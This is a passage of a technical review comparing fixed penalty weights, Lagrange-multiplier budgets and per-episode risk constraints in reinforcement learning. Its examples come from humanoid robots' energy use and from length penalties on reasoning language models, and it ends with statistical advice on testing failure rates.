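The duality result suggests that some weight should have worked, so the failure of nine weights is surprising. The PPO and budget methods also differed in other ways that might explain it. Huang and colleagues discounted rewards, including the PPO energy penalty, by 0.994 per step, but discounted energy under the budget by 0.90. At 100 steps per second, energy used half a second later counts 74 percent as much as immediate energy under the penalty, but only 0.5 percent as much under the budget. The penalized robot therefore had to learn how its present action would affect energy use well into the future, while the robot with the budget learned mostly from its energy use at that moment.

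The multiplier also started at zero, so the robot could learn to walk before energy use mattered, while the nine weights were constant. Aractingi and colleagues had already found with Solo12 that penalties work better when they rise gradually, so a fair comparison would test the multiplier against a weight that rises to its final value. The PPO policies also had a fixed weight on symmetry, and the team tried only one value for it.

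### The search moves from weights to budgets

Huang and colleagues had to search for their 60-joule budget. Their PPO policy used about 100 joules, so they tried budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and looked for the lowest that still let the robot learn to walk steadily in a set amount of training. Each training run took about four hours to converge. They found with a finer search that 50 joules also worked. They used budgets of 70 joules for walking at 0.15 metres per second and 80 joules for 0.2 metres per second.

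Trying five budgets is only slightly less work than trying nine weights, but the search for a budget is easier to plan. The energy use of an existing policy gives a starting point, and each result shows whether the next budget should be higher or lower. The other settings also needed little tuning. When the team varied the multiplier's learning rate by a factor of 100, all three runs ended close to 60 joules.

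A budget saves the most work when the application sets the limit. If a battery has to last for a two-hour mission, the designer can calculate the permitted watts and may need only one training run, but still wouldn't know the right weight. If the aim is to use as little energy as possible, the designer has to search for the lowest workable budget.

Most of the other goals kept their hand-set weights. The reward had twelve terms, including foot clearance, body height and smooth movement. When Huang and colleagues turned three of these terms into constraints as well, for five in total, the robot stayed upright for much less of the episode, and no method met the limit on self-collisions. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer ways to move without falling than a four-legged robot, so having many constraints leaves it little room to learn.

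### The same question in language models

Reasoning language models write out their working before answering, and each *token*, a word or part of a word, takes computing time. Some developers therefore add a penalty on answer length during training. Length replaces energy as the secondary goal, and accuracy is the task score. Tokens are easy to count, so these experiments avoid the problem of choosing an energy proxy.

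*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The penalty is based on the fraction by which an answer exceeds the budget, and is zero for shorter answers. The adaptive weight is a multiplier that adjusts to the average answer length during training. The table shows averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

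| Weight on excess length | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The adaptive weight gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than fixed weights of 0.001 and 0.01. Compared with a fixed weight of 0.05, its accuracy was 5.5 points higher and its responses were 115 tokens longer. Linear interpolation between the results for 0.01 and 0.05 gives an accuracy of about 42 percent at the adaptive run's length, so a fixed weight between those two would probably not have matched the adaptive weight's accuracy at that length.

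Liu and colleagues also cap the multiplier so that a short wrong answer can't get a higher reward than a long correct one. If answers can be up to 4,000 tokens long and the budget is 1,000, the longest answers have a cost of 3. With a multiplier of 1/3, a correct answer of that length gets a reward of 1 − (1/3 × 3) = 0, the same as a short wrong answer. With any higher multiplier, the wrong answer would get the higher reward.

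*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller and less consistent benefit. Its constant-weight and adaptive-weight versions use the same penalty term, which again counts only length above the target, so comparing them isolates the effect of changing the weight. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics competitions.

| Model size and target length | Constant weight | Adaptive weight |
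|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

The last row is practically a tie. For each model, Li and colleagues tried only one constant, which was also the adaptive weight's starting value. A different constant might have narrowed the gap in the other rows.

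None of these models kept to its target on the competition problems. Liu and colleagues' model also exceeded its budget of 1,000 tokens, averaging 1,643. A limit on average length applies to the questions used in training, and harder questions need longer answers. A robot that meets its energy budget on the training terrain could exceed it elsewhere for the same reason.

*DLER* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that no penalty has a special advantage. It compares several length penalties on a model with 7 billion parameters after improving the training procedure. After this improvement, changing the penalty moved the model along a single curve of accuracy against length, and no penalty gave both shorter and more accurate answers than the rest. Cutting answers off at a maximum length did as well as more elaborate penalties. This is what we would expect from the duality result when training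 works well. The findings also suggest that some earlier differences between penalties came from flaws in training.

### Collapse into short wrong answers

A language model can save tokens by reasoning very little, much as a robot can save energy by standing still. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model that initially had 88.8 percent accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and used 5,553 tokens per answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.3 times the answer's share of the maximum length. After 1,200 training steps, accuracy had fallen to 68.0 percent and answer length to 561 tokens. On 30 harder problems from the AIME 2025 competition, accuracy fell from 30 percent to zero.

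The training algorithm plays a large part in this. Lee, Liu and their colleagues all used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model answers each question several times. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a model gives two wrong answers to a question, with 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, their rewards differ only by a tiny length penalty, but the division turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. A correct answer and a wrong one would also get +1 and −1, so the model is trained as strongly to save ten tokens as to answer correctly.

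When the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, a smaller weight therefore does not weaken the push towards brevity. Only a weight of exactly zero removes it. An adaptive multiplier can reach zero, which gives it an advantage over a positive fixed weight under GRPO. This advantage may not carry over to the robot studies, which used PPO, because PPO does not divide by the spread within small groups of answers to one question.

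Lee and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they say the advantages grow without limit, which does not fit their own result of exactly 1 for a pair of answers. They also report that even a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers led to collapse. That test is hard to interpret because the printed reward for those runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what their explanation assumes. The formula for the run that fell to 68.0 percent does not have this problem.

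Rewarding brevity only in correct answers helps but does not always prevent collapse. In one of Lee and colleagues' two runs with this rule, the model kept 84.4 percent accuracy with 2,255 tokens, but in the other, accuracy fell to 59.6 percent with 591 tokens. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports better accuracy and shorter answers when only correct answers earn the length reward, and longer answers when wrong answers are also rewarded for brevity.

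Lee and colleagues' own method adjusts the weight on brevity during training. The weight grows by 2 percent per update while accuracy holds up and shrinks by 5 percent when accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more. This is similar to how the effort weight was adapted for simulated walkers. The method also compares length with the recent average for correct answers. The model finished with 88.4 percent accuracy and 2,134 tokens, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

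Stopping another run in time could have come close to this result. With one of the rewards that later caused training to collapse, the model had 87.6 percent accuracy and used 2,487 tokens after 400 steps. The difference in accuracy is four problems out of 500. The adaptive weight's main benefit here was that training could continue safely without anyone having to choose when to stop.

Constraints can cause a collapse too. Liu and colleagues first tried the standard version, in which an answer below the budget earns a bonus for every token it saves. On another mathematics model, accuracy during training fell from 40 to 8 percent, and answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The multiplier then fell, and the model recovered to 37.2 percent with 576 tokens, almost the same as with the version that gives no bonus below the budget. A fixed penalty does not allow this kind of recovery because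 its weight cannot fall. The version without the bonus is safer because it still lets answers drop below the budget during training but does not reward them for getting even shorter.

Setting a minimum accuracy protects the main score more directly than choosing a weight. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) describes a method that keeps reducing the length budget as long as the model performs above a set standard, so the designer chooses the required accuracy and the length is determined during training.

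### What a fair comparison would need

A comparison of a weight and a limit should use the same energy measure for both, which Wang and colleagues' comparison does not. The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of method. In *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a penalty on tokens gave 66.6 percent accuracy with 92 tokens on simple arithmetic word problems, while a penalty on the number of paragraphs gave 89.0 percent with 344 tokens. These results do not show which measure is better at a given length, because the penalties shortened the answers by such different amounts.

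Both methods should also get the same number of training runs for tuning. For a budget, that number has to include the runs used to find the limit, the multiplier's step size and its cap. For a weight, the runs should include at least one schedule that raises the penalty gradually. Each setting needs several random seeds, because a method that works well on average but often collapses is less useful than its average suggests.

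The results should then form two curves of task score against energy use, so that readers can compare scores at the same number of watts. A single point per method shows only that the policies make different trade-offs. Huang and colleagues used nine weights and five budgets, which is much of what such a plot requires. The weight sweeps used to test PEGrad and EIPO come closer to full curves than most.

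Two further runs would show what the multiplier contributes. The designer could first train a new policy with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value. If this policy does equally well, the multiplier's only contribution was to find the weight. If it does not, the designer could train another policy using the multiplier's recorded values as a preset schedule. If the policy trained on this schedule succeeds, the gradual change in weight helped, and it did not have to respond to the robot's behaviour during that run.

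## A good average or a positive score every time?

A robot can meet a required minimum of 70 points on average and still score below it in most episodes. In the earlier example with several gaits, the mixture of running and walking that averages 70 scores only 60 in three episodes out of four. Jogging scores 75 every time but uses 65 units of energy per episode, compared with 45 for the mixture.

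Most of the methods described so far control the expected return, which is an average over episodes. Fixed weights, Lagrange multipliers, EIPO and PEGrad all do this, and so do state-dependent multipliers, although they set a separate floor for each state. But Kliem and Dasgupta's phrase "consistently positive" refers to every episode.

A policy can meet a limit on average and still exceed it in many episodes. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to reach goals without touching obstacles, with a limit of 15 on the cost of contact in an episode. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier kept the average close to 15, but about 35 percent of episodes exceeded it. If the average was exactly 15, those episodes were on average nearly twice as far above the limit as the others were below it.

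### Utility of the average, or average utility

Suppose G is the list of totals from one episode, such as points scored and energy used, and u is a utility function. E stands for the average over episodes. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria:

- *Scalarized expected returns* (SER) is u(E[G]), the utility of the average outcome.
- *Expected scalarized returns* (ESR) is E[u(G)], the average of each episode's utility.

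SER and ESR are equal if u is a weighted sum, but they can differ if u has a threshold. Suppose u is 1 if the score is at least 70 and 0 otherwise. The mixture of running and walking gets a utility of 1 under SER, because its average score is 70, but only 0.25 under ESR. Jogging gets 1 under both.

A requirement that the score never fall below zero needs ESR. If u is 1 for a score of zero or more and 0 otherwise, E[u(G)] is the probability that an episode meets the requirement, and this probability must be 1. If the score has to be positive, u must also be 0 at a score of exactly zero.

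*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third criterion, which applies the utility function at every time step. This suits conditions that are dangerous the moment they occur, but is too strict for a game score. In capture the flag, a defender that makes an early tag (+2) and later lets the attacker grab the flag (−1) finishes with +1 despite the negative step.

Average results cannot show whether a policy gets a positive score every time or only a good average. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) explains that even a full plot of average return against average violations cannot separate the two. For example, a robot that scores 70 every time has the same average as one that alternates between −10 and 150, but only the first always gets a positive score.

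ESR is also harder to train for. Hayes and colleagues note that the Bellman equation no longer holds when u is nonlinear, because the value of the next point depends on the points already scored. A defender that is six points ahead near the end of a game can rest, while one that is level may need to chase. A policy can act differently in these situations only if its input includes the running score. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) similarly adds a running total of costs to the state.

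### Limiting the bad episodes

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad episode:

P(score < 0) ≤ δ

where δ is the failure rate the designer will accept. This probability is the average of a number that is 1 in a bad episode and 0 in a good one, so a Lagrange multiplier can in principle enforce the limit. Jung and colleagues used an equivalent form, which limits the cost that only a share δ of episodes may exceed. Their method kept the share of episodes over the limit close to its target of 10 or 20 percent in all three tasks.

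A chance constraint does not limit how bad the failures are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does take this into account. For a task score, it is the average over the worst share q of episodes. In the earlier example of nine episodes at +5 and one at −20, the worst 10 percent average −20 and the worst 20 percent average −7.5. Chow and colleagues use a formula for costs that, rewritten for scores, is

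CVaR = the maximum over ν of { ν − (1/q) × E[max(ν − score, 0)] }

Here ν is a threshold. For q = 0.2, the best threshold in the example is 5. One episode in ten falls 25 points short of it, so the average shortfall is 2.5 and CVaR is 5 − 2.5/0.2 = −7.5. The formula contains only an ordinary average, so training can adjust ν together with the policy and the Lagrange multiplier.

If the worst 10 percent of episodes average at least zero, no more than 10 percent can score below zero. A limit on CVaR is therefore stricter than a chance constraint with the same percentage.

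The table shows how four requirements apply to the robot that can stand, walk, jog or run, assuming it can pick a gait at random for each episode.

| Requirement | Choice that uses the least energy | Average score | Average energy | Episodes below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 70 | Walk 75%, run 25% | 70 | 45 | 75% |
| At least 70 in 90% of episodes | Jog 90%, stand 10% | 67.5 | 59.5 | 10% |
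| Worst 10% average at least 70 | Jog 96.7%, walk 3.3% | 74.5 | 63.8 | 3.3% |
| At least 70 in every episode | Jog | 75 | 65 | 0% |

The chance constraint lets the robot fail in 10 percent of episodes, and the robot saves the most energy by standing still in all of those episodes. Under the CVaR limit, an episode that scores zero counts much more heavily than one that scores 60, so the robot does better to walk occasionally. A designer who prefers a chance constraint can limit this loophole by also requiring a minimum average score.

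### Limits at every step

A chance constraint on a whole episode gives the agent only one yes-or-no result to learn from each time. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on this signal tended to stall. They instead used a signal at every step that marks whether the step is unsafe, and limited the average number of unsafe steps per episode. This works because the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed that average. If the average is at most 0.05, at most 5 percent of episodes contain an unsafe step.

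This substitute can be far too strict. If an unsafe episode typically contains 50 unsafe steps, an average limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode allows only one unsafe episode in 1,000.

Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres. Fewer episodes broke the limit with their method than with PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and the reward was similar. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their method with the right penalty weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task.

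Milosevic and colleagues call their method for simulated walkers *stochastic decision horizons*. Breaking a limit shortens the future that the agent counts. For each step, the training software does the following:

1. It measures how far the walker exceeds each limit and adds up the excesses to get c.
2. It calculates a continuation factor α = exp(−kc), where k sets the strength of the penalty. The factor is 1 if the walker is within every limit.
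3. It multiplies the current reward by α.
4. It also multiplies the discount factor by α, so all later rewards count for less.

The value of a step is therefore α × (reward + γ × value of the next state). The simulation continues after a violation, so the agent still gathers experience from the later steps.

The walkers' reward is 1 minus a measure of effort, so complete rest would earn 1 per step, or 100 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. But standing still violates the minimum speed requirement of 1.085 metres per second. The team measures the shortfall as a fraction of that minimum, so c is 1 at rest. With k = 0.2, α is about 0.82, and resting forever is worth only about 4. Walking within the limits for a reward of 0.8 per step is worth 80, so the agent has little reason to save effort by stopping.

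The method still does not guarantee success in every episode. It constrains the probability of surviving until a random moment, where α is the probability of continuing after each step. For these walkers, that moment comes on average 99 steps, or about 2.5 seconds, into a 25-second episode. Late in training, episodes with the 22-muscle body lasted 922 of 1,000 steps on average, so some still ended early.

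Milosevic and colleagues also tested two versions on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that limits the average cost per episode to 25. After a million steps, the more cautious version met the limit on six tasks and the other on five. Neither met it when a simulated car had to press buttons or a simple robot had to reach a series of goals. After three million steps, the less cautious version had cut the car's average cost to 4, within the limit, but it was not doing the task, and its average task reward was −1.6.

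Limits at every step protect an episode's score only if good steps add up to a good episode. They do when the task is walking at a set speed. In capture the flag, the score depends on a few rare events, and a rule based only on the current position and action cannot account for whether the defender is ahead.

### What protection against bad episodes costs

Avoiding bad episodes often lowers the average score. For example, always jogging scores about 8 points less than a mix of running and walking with the same average energy use. In Jung and colleagues' tests, the method that limited only the average cost had the highest return in all three tasks but also broke the limit most often.

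Rare failures are also hard to measure. If 1 percent of episodes fail, a batch of 1,000 contains about ten failures, give or take three, so the estimated failure rate has a standard error of nearly a third of its value.

Training on CVaR can waste much of the data. *Return Capping* (2025) describes the usual method, which runs many episodes and discards all but the worst. With q = 0.05, it discards 95 percent of them. Discarding the better episodes can also prevent the agent from learning from its successes, a problem that *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". Suppose an untrained robot stands still and scores zero in half of its episodes. The worst 5 percent all score zero, so they don't show which actions are better, and training discards the episodes in which the robot walked.

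*Return Capping* keeps all the episodes but limits how much a high return can count. This can work because, for a fixed ν, maximizing the CVaR formula is the same as maximizing the average of min(score, ν), which uses every episode. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also uses all the data, by adding a second term to the training objective.

Chance constraints do not always require much more data. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Lu and Yi (2026) proved in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the data needed to find a high-scoring policy grows at the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from logarithmic factors. Showing that the policy meets its failure limit takes additional data, which quadruples when the safety margin halves. The proof assumes a solver that can find a nearly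 optimal policy among those that pass the safety check, and ordinary neural network training does not provide such a solver.

They also simulated a battery on a small power grid. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, their method found an acceptable policy in 59 of 60 trials. A method that enforced the same failure rate through a strict limit on average cost found none with up to 10,000 samples.

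### When an average is enough

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) supports using averages when a policy runs many times and its results add up. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose early arrivals can make up for late ones if the employer is flexible, but not if the employer fines every late arrival.

The same reasoning can apply to a game score. Suppose an agent scores +5 in 90 percent of games and −20 in the rest. It will lose about ten games in a season of 100, but its season total will be zero or less only if it loses at least 20. If the games are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 500. Someone who cares only about the season total has little reason to accept a lower average score in exchange for better results in the worst games.

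This argument is weaker if failures occur together. For example, if the agent loses whenever the wind is strong, a windy season could end with a negative total. The argument fails if one bad episode prevents later ones, as when a boat sinks.

An average is often more suitable for energy than for the task score, because a fleet's electricity bill adds up over all its trips. A designer can therefore limit average energy use while putting a chance constraint on the score. But if a robot has to complete each episode on a single battery charge, energy use also needs a limit per episode.

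### Testing whether the score is always positive

Researchers can test whether the finished policy scores above zero every time by running it many times and counting the episodes that score zero or less. Suppose they find none in 100 independent episodes. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.03. At 95 percent confidence, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 percent.

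More generally, after n episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, and no finite number of episodes can show that it is zero.

A hundred games with one trained defender are also weak evidence about the training method, because another random seed might produce a worse defender. Even if ten training runs all produce reliable policies, by the same calculation the true failure rate could still be about one run in four. Combining results across runs can hide an unreliable policy. If nine policies never fail and the tenth fails in 30 percent of its games, the combined failure rate is only 3 percent.

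Researchers should also report results separately for each opponent, because in capture the flag, waiting in one place worked much better against the easy attacker than against the hard one. They should give the share of episodes that score zero or less for each seed and opponent, along with the lowest score. Mestres and colleagues report a similar measure, the share of episodes with at least one safety violation, averaged over five seeds.

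The test episodes should be new, as when choosing from a set of policies. One of Lu and Yi's methods accepts a policy only if its failure rate in new episodes, plus a margin, is within the limit. For a limit of 5 percent, a margin of 2.5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, their formula requires about 2,950 episodes. With the rule of three, about 60 episodes are enough if none of them fails. If a policy does not pass, Lu and Yi's method returns "unresolved", because the policy may still meet the limit.
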